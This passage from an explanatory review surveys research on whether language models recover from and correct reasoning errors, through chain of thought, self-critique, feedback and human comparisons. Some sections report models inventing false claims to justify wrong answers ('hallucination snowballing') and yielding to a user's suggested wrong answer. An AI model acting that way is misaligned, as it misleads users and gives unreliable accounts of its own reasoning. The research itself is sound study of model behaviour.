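How much this adds depends on how many tokens the model writes. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, showed that the model gains little if the number of tokens grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. If the number grows in proportion to the input's length, the model can follow any process with a fixed number of possible states, such as the arrangements of the cups. If the number can grow as any polynomial in that length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary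 computer can solve in polynomial time. Some of these results depend on unproved but widely accepted conjectures. The results describe what a transformer could compute with the right parameters, which training may not find.

He, Fan and colleagues (2026) proved in *Ceiling of a Task* that replacing a trained model's chain of thought with filler, or with a restatement of the question, limits the model to what a network of fixed depth can achieve, however it was trained. When they erased the chains of open reasoning models on two sets of competition mathematics problems, accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the tokens of a chain reduced accuracy as much as erasing it, while shuffling its sentences didn't reduce accuracy. The models were evidently using what they had written, although the experiment doesn't show how much of it was revision rather than straightforward working.

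Given these results, "answers once" can mean two different things. A model that must commit to an answer in its first token has one pass to solve the problem, and it can't also check the result in that pass if checking takes many sequential steps. A model that writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning first makes 5,000 passes, and each can use what earlier ones produced. The user sees one answer in both cases. LeCun's contrast with people is fair for a model that answers immediately, but a reasoning model can use more computation on a harder problem by writing more.

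### When models build on their mistakes

A model may fail to correct an error even when it has room to do so. One possible reason is that much of its training text is finished writing, from which the writers have already removed their mistakes. When the model generates an answer, it has to continue from its own text, including any mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias.

Dziri and colleagues traced how errors spread through the step-by-step working of GPT-3 and GPT-4 on multiplication, logic puzzles and an optimisation problem. They distinguished local errors, where the model gets a step wrong despite correct inputs, from propagated errors, where it performs a step correctly on wrong inputs. Propagated errors were usually more common.

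Dziri and colleagues also found that 82.3% of the correct final answers to one kind of multiplication problem came after at least one error in the working. They suspect that the models had memorised many of the products, so a right answer after a wrong step is weak evidence that a model noticed the error.

In 2023 Muru Zhang and colleagues named one form of this problem "hallucination snowballing". They asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 questions such as whether a particular number is prime. The models often gave a wrong answer immediately and then made further false claims to justify it. When the researchers asked about those claims separately, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its mistakes and GPT-4 recognised 87%, so ignorance can't explain most of them. The models had answered before working the problem out, and then produced working that fit the answer. Many participants in Trouche and colleagues' study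 similarly wrote arguments for their wrong quick answers and kept them.

Wrong tokens can even disrupt a step that doesn't depend on them. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the numbers multiplied, so errors earlier in the product shouldn't affect it. Yet *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic* (2024) reports that models predicted the last digit more accurately, and with more confidence, when they were given the correct earlier digits. One possible explanation the paper suggests is that the model detects that its output is wrong and continues as if its task were to write a wrong answer. This would be a kind of error detection, but it would make the answer worse. The unfamiliar string of digits may also simply have made the last digit harder to predict.

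### Errors planted in the working

A model may score well on long answers because it makes very few errors, so a high score can't show whether it recovers from them. Planting an error tests this directly. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, a model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution to a mathematics problem. Another model then changed one detail, such as a number or an operation, so that following the altered working would lead to a wrong answer. The original model continued the altered text as its own, with no hint of the change.

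The researchers also had every model continue from altered working written by a different model. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers on grade-school word problems.

| Model | No planted error | Error in its own working | Error in another model's working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 | 8.8 |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7 | 9.3 | 9.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8 | 12.1 | 16.3 |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2 | 66.4 | 24.0 |
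| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 | 46.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1 | 41.8 | 39.0 |
| R1 | 96.4 | 89.3 | 87.0 |

The three smallest models rarely recovered. LLaMA and Qwen, which are not reasoning models, still reached the right answer more than 40% of the time after an error in their own working. R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, lost only about seven percentage points of accuracy. QwQ, the other reasoning model, recovered well from errors in its own working but poorly from errors in another model's. The researchers think its habit of checking itself depended on the style of the text it was continuing. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, but their results are enough to show that r isn't zero.

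In one problem, a building has 15 floors with 8 flats on each, and three quarters of the flats are occupied. The researchers' alteration changed the 8 to a 6. LLaMA continued with the wrong number until it reached 67.5 occupied flats. It then wrote that there can't be half a flat, went back to the question, found the 8, and worked out the right answer. A result that made no sense triggered the correction, much like the pupil's suspiciously low 75.

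Other recoveries are harder to interpret. In a problem about ice cream, the altered working gave 20 servings per carton instead of the 15 in the question. Nemo divided by 15 anyway and never mentioned the 20. It may have noticed the discrepancy, or it may just have taken the number from the question and ignored its own working. The final answer is right either way, so the recovery rates in the table don't measure how often the models noticed an error.

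The planted errors may also have been unusually easy to catch. Many contradicted the question, which was still in the model's context, so the model had something to check its working against, as people do when they misspeak. A model that has misunderstood the question doesn't have a reliable comparison. The researchers acknowledge that an error from another model may look more out of place than the model's own errors do. Models also often fail to correct their own errors when they would correct the same errors in someone else's work. Researchers call this the self-correction blind spot.

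Even so, the results count against the claim that a model can't recover because it writes one token at a time. LLaMA and R1 both write that way, and R1 recovered about twice as often, so something else must explain the difference. R1's training, which rewarded correct final answers, is a likely candidate.

### Models that can rewrite earlier tokens

Instead of writing from left to right, a text-diffusion model starts with a sequence of blanks or random tokens and fills it in over several passes, working on many positions at once. In some designs, a token stays fixed once the model has filled it in. Other designs let the model blank out a token and choose again, so it could replace 75 with 85 and leave no trace of the mistake. The simple form of LeCun's formula doesn't apply to models that can replace tokens, because a wrong token doesn't have to remain in the text.

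A model that can overwrite tokens still has to choose which ones to overwrite. If it chooses those it is least confident about, it will tend to keep a wrong number that it considers highly probable. The number of passes also matters. The proof by He and colleagues covers any procedure that runs a transformer a fixed number of times, however long the problem is. If the usual conjectures hold, a text-diffusion model that always finished in 20 passes could lose track of the cups once the list of instructions was long enough, even if it rewrote every word of its answer.

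## What happens when a model is asked to check its own answer?

In the planted-error experiments, nobody told the models to look for a mistake. A model that is asked to check its answer doesn't have to decide to check, so the request tests only whether it can detect, locate and correct an error. Researchers have run this test many times since 2023, and their results seem to contradict one another. Much of the disagreement comes from what else they told the model when they asked.

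### Answer, critique, revise

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) sets out the basic loop. A model answers a question, is prompted to criticise its answer, and is then prompted to use the criticism to write a better one. The loop runs up to four times, and the model receives its earlier drafts and criticisms whenever it revises. The same model performs every step, with no extra training. The prompts contain examples of good criticism, which identifies a particular fault and proposes a change. For a program that adds the numbers from 1 to N one at a time, the criticism might recommend the formula N(N + 1)/2.

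Having a model repeatedly criticize and revise its own answer worked best on tasks where an answer can be better or worse without being wrong. The preference score for GPT-4's conversational replies rose from 25.4% to 74.6%, but its accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. The models were poor at detecting errors in mathematics. ChatGPT responded "everything looks good" when criticizing its answers to 94% of the problems, although about a quarter of its answers were wrong. When an outside source told the model whether its answer was wrong, the gain in mathematics rose to more than five percentage points.

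Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, used a similar loop for tasks that a model can attempt several times. After a failed attempt, the model writes a note about what went wrong, and it reads its last few notes before trying again. A separate evaluator decides whether an attempt has failed, and its source of information depended on the task:

- For questions about Wikipedia articles, it compared the model's answer with the correct one.
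- For household tasks in a text-based game, it used either another model's judgement or a simple rule. The rule called for reflection if the model kept repeating an action with the same result, or took more than 30 actions.
- For programming, it used tests that the model had written itself.

Reflexion raised accuracy on the Wikipedia questions by 20 percentage points, but the evaluator used the right answers to decide when the model should try again. The household tasks are better evidence of what a model can do without an answer key. The model completed 130 of 134 of them with a simple rule that detected when it was stuck but did not specify what to do instead.

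### Revising without outside information

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured how much earlier gains from self-correction had depended on knowing the right answer. Models answered questions, reviewed their answers and answered again. When the researchers used the correct answers to decide when to stop, GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. Without the correct answers, it fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. GPT-4's accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell less, from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. After two rounds without the correct answers, every model was less accurate on every set of questions than it had been at first.

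Even the improvement to 89.7% shows little about GPT-3.5's ability to correct itself. Each question had five options. A model that guessed at random among the untried options whenever it was told it was wrong would fix half of its errors in two rounds, which would have raised GPT-3.5's score to 87.9%.

The effect of revision on accuracy depends on how often the model changes right answers to wrong ones, as well as how often it fixes wrong ones. A model that is right 95% of the time and changes 2% of its right answers to wrong ones loses 1.9 percentage points, so it has to fix 38% of its wrong answers to keep the same accuracy. A model that is usually right therefore has to be very selective about which answers it changes. If researchers stop the model as soon as its answer is right, it can't replace a right answer with a wrong one, so accuracy can't fall however badly the model judges its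 own work.

Huang and colleagues found a different problem in one of Self-Refine's tasks, writing a sentence that contains 20 to 30 given concepts. In the original experiment, revision had raised the score from 44% to 67%. But the feedback prompt had explained the task more fully than the first prompt did. When they put the fuller instructions in the first prompt, the first draft scored 81.8%, and revision lowered the score to 75.1%.

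One experiment tested whether models gained from criticism or just from having more attempts. Several copies of ChatGPT read and debated one another's answers. With nine responses per problem, debate got 83.0% of grade-school mathematics problems right, while taking the most common of nine independent answers got 88.2%.

The wording of the request explains some of the losses. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy in mathematics fell from 91.5% to 88.0% after one round with the default prompt, which included the instruction "report any serious problems you find". With a prompt only to verify its answer and explain, its accuracy fell to 91.0%, a drop of one question in 200. Llama 2 still lost four points with the milder wording, and many more after a second round.

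Ryo Kamoi and colleagues made similar criticisms in a 2024 survey of the field, arguing that impractical set-ups and unfair comparisons had often made self-correction look better than it was. They concluded that prompting alone had worked only on tasks unusually well suited to self-correction, but that reliable outside feedback or large-scale training could make it work more widely.

### Finding the error and fixing it

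Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, tested separately whether models can find mistakes and whether they can correct them. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to tasks such as sorting words alphabetically, and marked the first mistake, if any, in each. In one solution, PaLM 2 correctly sorts "phone" before "ponderosa" but leaves out "hypochlorite". GPT-4 did best at finding the first mistake or recognising that there was none, but was right only 52.9% of the time. People with no special expertise marked most of the tasks, and they agreed almost perfectly about where the mistakes were.

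When models checked each step separately, they found more of the mistakes but also objected to more of the correct solutions. The chance of a wrong objection compounds with each step, as the chance of an error does in LeCun's argument. If a model wrongly objects to 5% of correct steps, it will find fault with about 40% of correct ten-step solutions.

When Tyen and colleagues told a model where its first mistake was and had it continue from that point, its results improved on all five tasks. They concluded that models can correct errors but can't find them. Samanta and colleagues consider the improvement unsurprising, because continuing from a correct beginning takes only the ability to solve the problem. A model that is told the location also learns that there is an error, and noticing that is often the harder part.

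*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models struggled to locate the first error in a student's work even when they had a correct solution to compare it with. Students may solve a problem differently, so a step that doesn't match that solution isn't necessarily wrong.

Li's 2026 experiments also showed that the most accurate model fixed the smallest share of its own errors, which Li calls an "accuracy-correction paradox". DeepSeek's chat model got 94% of the mathematics problems right but fixed only 5 of its 30 errors, or 17%. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku got 66% and 70% right and fixed 27% and 29% of their errors. Li attributes this to stronger models making fewer but "deeper" errors. Arithmetic slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's errors more often came from misreading the problem or reasoning badly about it. This resembles the difference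 between human slips and mistakes.

DeepSeek made only 30 errors, so the difference in correction rates could be chance. The models also classified their own errors, which they may do badly. But we should expect some difference of this kind, because the problems a strong model still gets wrong are mostly hard. The weaker models also didn't end up more accurate than DeepSeek. If no model changed a right answer to a wrong one, GPT-3.5 would have risen to about 75% and DeepSeek to 95%.

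Li also asked the models to locate the error, then gave them their own answers as hints. With the hints, GPT-3.5's correction rate fell from 27% to 16%, and Claude's from 29% to 13%. Li writes that hints hurt all the models, but DeepSeek fixed 8 errors with them and 5 without. Unlike the hints from Tyen and colleagues, these could be wrong, and a wrong hint may have stopped a model from solving the problem from scratch.

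Models locate their errors better when their reasoning is clearly divided. Samanta and colleagues tested eight models on reasoning written as separate thoughts and on the same reasoning joined into continuous text. When the thoughts were separate, 36–90% of the models' attempts to locate an error left an error-free beginning to continue from, compared with 17–67% when the text was continuous. The researchers used the consensus of three Claude models to judge whether a beginning was error-free, and that consensus may be wrong. Continuing from an error-free beginning led to a right answer 2.7 times as often as continuing from a faulty one, although problems with easily located errors may also be easier to solve.

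The models did much worse when they had to decide for themselves whether an answer was wrong. They flagged about 76% of wrong answers, but also about 25% of right ones. They corrected 10.8% of the wrong answers and changed 3.9% of the right ones to wrong ones. Revision at those rates raises a model's accuracy only if it starts below about 73%.

### Tasks where a second look helps

In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five newer models revise their answers with no outside information. One task was to choose true or false for each variable in a logical formula so that the whole formula is true. Such a combination can be very hard to find, but it is easy to check by substituting the values. Another task was to answer multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning. The table gives the percentage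 of correct answers.

| Model | Logic, first answer | Logic, revised | Exam, first answer | Exam, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 | 65.0 | 9.5 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 | 93.6 | 11.0 | 13.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 | 92.7 | 13.5 | 20.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 | 82.9 | 16.5 | 23.5 |
| Gemini Pro (3 for logic, 2.5 for the exam) | 97.0 | 100.0 | 34.2 | 35.4 |

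These results contradict any general claim that models can't improve their reasoning unaided. On the logic problems, Mistral changed a wrong answer to a right one on 32.5% of the questions and a right answer to a wrong one on only 2.1%. If it had ignored its first answers and solved every problem again, it would probably have lost more of the right ones, so it seems to have checked its answers and kept those that passed.

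The exam results look more like answering again than checking. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from wrong to right on 10.6% of the questions and from right to wrong on 9.3%, a net gain of only 1.3 percentage points. On an expert question, a model can often check its answer only against the knowledge that produced it. People had the same difficulty with reasoning problems.

Stav and colleagues found a similar pattern in a large collection of reasoning tasks. Revision tended to help more on the kinds of task whose answers two other models rated as easier to check. It did little or nothing for tasks like recommending a film. The study didn't compare revision with taking the most common of several independent answers, so some of the gains may come from having another attempt.

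A model asked to check its answer can also change it almost regardless of whether it was wrong. In the word game Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words and away from others. When Stav and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to reconsider its clues, it changed them in about 99% of turns and its score fell, while the other four models' scores rose.

Asking a model to revise its answer repeatedly brings diminishing returns. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on the same questions in two formats, with up to five rounds of revision. When the models wrote free answers, they made most of their useful corrections in the first round or two, and later rounds increasingly turned right answers into wrong ones. When they chose from a list, they changed their answers much less, so they kept right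 answers but seldom corrected wrong ones.

### Repeating the same failure

Many real tasks have no single right answer, but do have rules an answer must follow. *Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) asked eight models to write trick questions like the one about the bat and ball. Each question needed a tempting wrong answer and one right answer, and couldn't be copied from a published test. Three models judged the questions and rejected any that broke a rule. The model that wrote a rejected question then explained the failure, gave itself advice and tried again.

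Only 23% of the models' first questions were valid. After the second attempt, 44% were valid, but the score couldn't have fallen, because the models replaced only the rejected questions. Telling a model to replace its failed questions, without asking it to reflect, worked about as well as two of the three kinds of reflection. Of the second attempts that failed, 85% failed in the same way as the first attempt.

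That figure is less bad than it sounds because some kinds of failure were very common. About 75% of the second failures would have been the same kind as the first by chance alone. The judges also agreed only moderately with human raters. Still, the models repeated their failures more often than they would have by chance, even after writing down what had gone wrong.

In one case, OpenAI's o4-mini chose a well-known riddle about lily pads that double in area every day. It wrongly concluded that the riddle, though widely shared, was not part of the published tests. On its second attempt, it justified the same riddle again. The model applied the rule against copying, but reflecting on that rule couldn't correct its false belief about where the riddle came from. Models marketed for reasoning did no better than the others.

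### When the feedback is right

If models failed only because they couldn't detect their errors, they should succeed once someone tells them exactly what is wrong. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini was given the correct answer, along with a full solution where one existed, and explained the error without revealing the answer. The tested model then tried again, up to ten times in all.

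The feedback helped the models a great deal, mostly in the first few attempts, but they then stopped improving. On competition mathematics, even the best models stayed 15–25% below the accuracy the researchers calculated the models would reach if they used all the feedback. On multiple-choice questions, models often kept returning to one or two options after learning that they were wrong, even though ruling out each wrong option would have led to the right answer.

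Jiang and colleagues attribute most of the remaining errors to resistance to feedback, meaning that the feedback was clear and accurate but the model failed to use it. Some of this may be inability, as when a student reads a correct explanation and still can't solve the problem. But inability can't explain why a model would choose an option already shown to be wrong. Overconfidence doesn't seem to explain it either, because in a test on multiplication problems, the probability that models gave to their first answers didn't predict how well they did after feedback.

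Newer models are much better at using simple feedback. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on writing tasks with rules that a program can check, such as writing an exact number of words while keeping certain phrases. After each draft, the program listed every remaining violation, and the model could revise up to eight times. GPT-5.6 Sol met all the requirements in 99.8% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 99.0%. The smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B, did so in 17.4%.

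Differences in the first drafts don't account for this range. When several small models started from identical drafts, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded at least 42 percentage points more often than the models it was compared with. In failed attempts, models often reproduced one of their earlier drafts exactly, even though the program had already identified what was wrong with it.

Incomplete use of feedback is therefore not a fixed limit of language models, at least when they are told exactly what to change. A model can add six words to a paragraph without understanding why it was short. A hint about a mathematics problem leaves the model more to work out, so the success of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 on word counts doesn't show how well they would use one.

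### "Are you sure?"

People often ask a model to check its answer by saying "Are you sure?" In ordinary conversation, this question usually means that the speaker doubts the answer, and speakers tend to doubt answers that are wrong. A model, or a person, can therefore reasonably treat the question as some evidence of an error. But in an experiment that challenges every answer, being challenged is not evidence that an answer is wrong. A model that changes its answer may have found a fault in it or may be yielding to pressure.

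The FlipFlop experiment in *Are You Sure?* (2023) challenged models' answers to classification questions. Accuracy fell, and the most damaging wording of the challenge reduced it almost three times as much as the least damaging. If the models had only been re-examining the question, the wording should have mattered much less. Yet every model was more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one, so the changes weren't just a response to pressure.

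Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, repeated the test with five models and about 5,100 mathematics problems, half of them unanswerable. The three challenges were "Are you sure?", a question asking whether the model was sure that its particular answer was correct, and "Shouldn't it be 36?", where 36 was always wrong.

On the answerable problems, GPT-4o kept more than 99% of its right answers whichever challenge it faced, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept about 98%. After "Are you sure?", a DeepSeek model kept only 57% and a small Mistral model 64%. The exact DeepSeek and Mistral figures are doubtful because the overall accuracies in the study's appendix are too low to be consistent with them, but the appendix also shows large losses for both models.

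GPT-4o was also steady when it was wrong, keeping over 70% of its wrong answers and seldom changing one to the right answer. Claude kept somewhat fewer of its wrong answers and corrected 12–24% of them, though it had only about 50 to correct. The DeepSeek model corrected more than 60% of its wrong answers, but it changed answers so readily that it did badly on questions it had first answered correctly.

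Like the models in the FlipFlop experiment, GPT-4o and Claude were far more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one. They may have checked their answers and found faults, or they may have just solved the problem again. A model tends to give the same answer to an easy question each time and varying answers to a hard one, so a fresh attempt would mostly change wrong answers, even if the model never judged the old ones.

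Suggesting a specific wrong answer, 36, is a better test of whether a model gives in to the user, because a model that solved the problem again would rarely arrive at that number. GPT-4o gave 36 hardly more often after the suggestion than after the other challenges. Claude kept its answer on most answerable problems but gave 36 on 1,127 of the 2,600 unanswerable ones. When it had wrongly given a number for an unanswerable problem, it withdrew the number 34–46% of the time after the other two challenges, but only 13% of the time after the suggestion of 36. Claude might have read the suggestion as a clue to missing information, but 36 didn't follow from anything in the problem.

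The unanswerable problems also show whether models point out a difficulty before anyone challenges them. In one, each of Faye's 16 rows contains −6 crayons, and the model has to work out how many crayons she has. A person would probably ask what −6 crayons means, but Claude multiplied the numbers and gave −96 as its final answer. Across all the unanswerable problems, the models avoided giving a number only 18–45% of the time.

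Lachenmaier and colleagues estimate that in 42–70% of wrong answers to unanswerable problems, depending on the model, the models mentioned what was wrong with the question and then answered it anyway. The estimate is rough, because it comes from a simple classifier that was 75% accurate. In Nelson and Narens's terms, these models had some monitoring but too little control, like a pupil who notices that a sum looks wrong but hands it in anyway. The instructions may have contributed, since they required a final answer in a box and didn't mention that a problem might have none.

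## Do people revise better than models under the same conditions?

Most of the evidence on people comes from different tasks than the evidence on models, so it can't show whether people revise better. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) gave crowdworkers and language models the same questions, instructions and chance to change an answer. People improved their answers, but the models mostly didn't.

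### The two-pass experiment

In the first pass, a person or a model answers a question and explains the answer in a sentence or two. In the second pass, the reviser sees the question again with an earlier answer and its explanation, and can keep the answer or change it. In self-revision, the earlier answer is the reviser's own. In peer-revision, people revise other people's answers and models revise other models' answers. In cross-revision, people revise models' answers and models revise people's.

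Tao and colleagues used three tasks:

- **Film ratings.** The reviser reads one of 908 film reviews and guesses its rating from 1 to 10. The score is the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between the guesses and the real ratings, so lower is better.
- **Mathematics.** Each of 709 questions shows a problem, a selected answer that may be wrong, and four lines of reasoning. The task is to pick the reasoning that leads to the selected answer, so it tests following an argument more than solving a problem.
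- **Time.** Each of 250 questions asks about the order of events in a text. The answers are free-form, and another model marks them.

The five main models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B, Mistral Large and DeepSeek's R1, the only reasoning model among them. About 10 to 15 people worked on each task. They were English speakers in India with at least a high-school education, and the researchers aimed to have five people answer each question.

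The table gives the error for film ratings and the percentage of correct answers for the other two tasks.

| Reviser | Film error, first | Film error, revised | Maths, first | Maths, revised | Time, first | Time, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (average) | 2.43 | 2.00 | 83.0 | 88.0 | 38.2 | 40.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.59 | 2.06 | 82.9 | 81.5 | 53.6 | 54.8 |
| GPT-4o | 1.76 | 2.02 | 80.1 | 78.7 | 52.8 | 52.8 |
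| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.01 | 2.24 | 77.6 | 77.5 | 49.2 | 48.4 |
| Mistral Large | 1.76 | 1.86 | 75.0 | 74.3 | 45.6 | 46.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.79 | 1.94 | 94.8 | 95.3 | 53.6 | 52.0 |

Tao and colleagues report that people's relative improvement was 17.8% on film ratings, 6.0% on mathematics and 4.7% on questions about time. In absolute terms, people's accuracy rose by 5 percentage points in mathematics and 1.8 on the time questions.

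The mathematics task allows the closest comparison because people and Claude started with almost the same score. People improved from 83.0% to 88.0%, equivalent to about 35 more correct answers out of 709. Claude fell from 82.9% to 81.5%, or about 10 fewer. A higher starting score therefore can't explain why Claude failed to improve.

People and models started much further apart on film ratings. Every model's ratings got worse when revised, and Claude's error rose by 29%. But people had started with a larger error than any of the models, and their revised ratings were only about as accurate as Llama's first ones.

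Tao and colleagues also tested two newer models on mathematics, averaging five runs. After revision, GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell from 96.8% to 96.4%, or about three questions, and GPT-5.2's fell from 84.2% to 83.1%, or about eight. GPT-5-mini had only about 23 wrong answers to correct, and it was more accurate before revising than people were after revising.

### Revising compared with answering again

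Tao and colleagues tested whether seeing an earlier answer helped by running the second pass ten times with the model's first answer and ten times without it. On film ratings, all five models did significantly worse when they saw their first answer. On mathematics, Claude did slightly but significantly worse, and the other four did about equally well either way. Tao and colleagues conclude that models that appear to reflect on an answer are generating a new one, influenced by the first.

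Equal accuracy doesn't prove that, because a model could check its answers, keep most of them and still score the same as if it had started again. The paper also states that no model did significantly better with its first answer than without it, but its table of tests shows one that did. On the time questions, Claude was right 54.8% of the time with its first answer and 53.0% without it. Random variation between runs is unlikely to explain the difference, even allowing for the 15 comparisons in the table. But the gain is only four or five questions, so it might not hold for a different set. People also gained 1.8 percentage points on the same task, and Tao and colleagues report no significance test for that gain.

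Cross-revision, in which people and models revise answers given by others, tests whether the models failed because their own first answers were too poor to build on. People improved others' answers, or at least made them no worse, on nearly every combination of task and source. They even improved film ratings from models that had initially been more accurate than people. Models usually made one another's film ratings worse but mostly improved people's. Tao and colleagues think models pull any rating toward the one they would normally give, which helps when the original rating is less accurate than that. On mathematics, only R1 improved answers from most sources.

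Both people and models changed other revisers' answers more often than their own, and the difference was larger for models. The instructions were the same in both cases, so a label identifying whose answer it was can't have caused the difference. A model may disagree more often with an answer it wouldn't have given.

### Detecting and correcting

The models changed wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as right ones on mathematics, but only about 0.9 to 1.6 times as often on film ratings. Tao and colleagues take the mathematics result as evidence that the models detect their errors. Some of the effect may come from generating the answer again, which also changes mostly wrong answers.

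Even a high ratio may not be enough to raise accuracy, because a model that is usually right has few errors to fix. If a model is right 80% of the time and replaces wrong answers with one of the other three options at random, it has to change wrong answers at 12 times the rate of right ones to keep its accuracy from falling.

Tao and colleagues next told the models whether each mathematics answer was right, so the models no longer had to detect their own errors. The models then kept 97–99.9% of their right answers. R1 corrected 41.3% of its wrong ones, Claude 37.2%, GPT-4o 33.4%, Mistral 17.1% and Llama 16.8%. Ruling out the first answer and guessing among the other three would correct 33.3%. Mistral and Llama did worse than that, so they must often have repeated an answer they had just been told was wrong or switched to another plausible wrong one. GPT-4o scored 7.4 percentage points higher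 than when it revised without help, but guessing would have corrected about as many of its errors.

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, got somewhat better results from a similar test. Ackerman told models that an earlier answer was wrong, without showing them that answer, and asked for a different one. In comparison runs, Ackerman told them instead that their response had been "lost in transmission". In the detailed analysis of multiple-choice questions, nearly all the models beat chance on questions they had first got wrong, but even the best model avoided its old answer only about half as much as it should have. Ackerman notes that comparable studies with people are still needed. Tao and colleagues don't report giving people their right-or-wrong test either, so nobody knows whether the crowdworkers would have corrected more than 41% of their errors.

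### Does revision need new information?

Tao and colleagues argue that models fail to correct their own answers because they receive no outside information while revising, and without it they can't reduce their uncertainty about the right answer. If this is right, better prompts and more rounds of revision won't help.

The argument comes from information theory, which measures uncertainty in bits. Let x be the question, a the first answer and y the right answer. The model produced a from x, using what it learned in training and some random choices of tokens. The random choices have nothing to do with the right answer, so for someone who already has the question and the model's training, a adds nothing about y:

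H(y | x, a) = H(y | x)

Here H(y | x) is the uncertainty about y that remains once x is known. The equation is correct, but it doesn't imply that revision can't help. In mathematics, the question usually determines the answer, so H(y | x) is zero before anyone has attempted the problem. A pupil who writes 75 for 47 + 38 has all the information needed to get 85, but has made a mistake in the calculation.

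The standard theory ignores this difference because it assumes a reasoner with unlimited computation. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate the problem with an intercepted message in code. In the standard theory, the coded message contains as much information about the enemy's plans as the plain text does, because unlimited computation could decode it. For anyone who can't break the code, it is nearly useless. Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to the methods of prediction that a particular observer can use:

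usable information = uncertainty without the message − uncertainty with the message

Both uncertainties are what remains after the observer makes the best prediction it can. Decoding the message increases its usable information, even though nothing new arrives from outside. Working through a mathematics problem can do the same.

Even a wrong first answer can be useful, because it gives the reasoner something to check. If someone adds 38 and 47 and gets 75, subtracting 38 from 75 gives 37 instead of 47, which exposes the mistake. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) shares Tao and colleagues' premise that a model can't create information it doesn't already have, but explains that a model can still improve because models are often better at verifying answers than at producing them. This fits the results of Stav and colleagues, whose models improved greatly without outside information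 on logic puzzles with easily checked answers.

People are a counterexample too. A crowdworker who rereads a question and their own answer receives no more outside information than a model does, and the equation applies to both. If it ruled out improvement, people couldn't have improved by revising their own answers. Tao and colleagues could reply that the workers gained something between passes, such as practice on other questions. But then the explanation would be a difference in the experiment rather than anything about revision itself.

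The paper's measure of "information gain" doesn't support the explanation either. Tao and colleagues calculate it from how often a model gives the right answer over ten runs. If a model goes from five right answers to eight, it gains log₂(0.8/0.5), or about 0.68 bits, whether or not it received any new information. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the measure adds no evidence beyond accuracy and error. A gain near zero therefore can't explain why the models didn't improve, because it is the same result in different units.

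The argument is stronger for film ratings. Two people could write the same review and give different ratings, so some uncertainty would remain after any amount of thought. But people still had plenty of room to improve, since their first ratings were worse than every model's.

A weaker version of the argument holds. We shouldn't expect better answers if the second pass only repeats the first pass's computation. The reviser has to do something different, such as checking by another method or working for longer. People could think for as long as they liked, but the instructions told the models to give the answer first and a short comment after it, so of the five main models only R1 could do any new working before committing to a revised answer.

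### How similar were the conditions?

Tao and colleagues gave people and models the same prompts, which described the reviser's own answer as "another annotator's" and asked the reviser to agree or disagree. This description probably helped people, because in experiments by Trouche and colleagues, people were better at rejecting their own bad arguments when they thought the arguments were someone else's. The crowdworkers had hundreds of questions to answer, so many of them may not have recognised their earlier answers. The 5-point gain in mathematics may therefore overestimate how well people revise answers they know are theirs.

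The effect on models is harder to predict. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city and then to choose again. Without advice, Google's Gemma 3 never changed its first answer when it could see that answer labelled as its own, but sometimes did when the answer was hidden. It also overreacted to advice that contradicted its answer. When that answer was hidden, it lowered its confidence about 2.6 times as much as the advice justified. GPT-4o showed both tendencies. A prompt that disguises a model's own answer and invites disagreement may therefore make the model more likely to abandon a correct answer.

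Tao and colleagues tested whether the prompt's wording affected the result on film ratings by telling the models to revise only if they found a specific error. The models then made far fewer changes, and revision did less harm, though it still did some. The original wording therefore explains part of the result.

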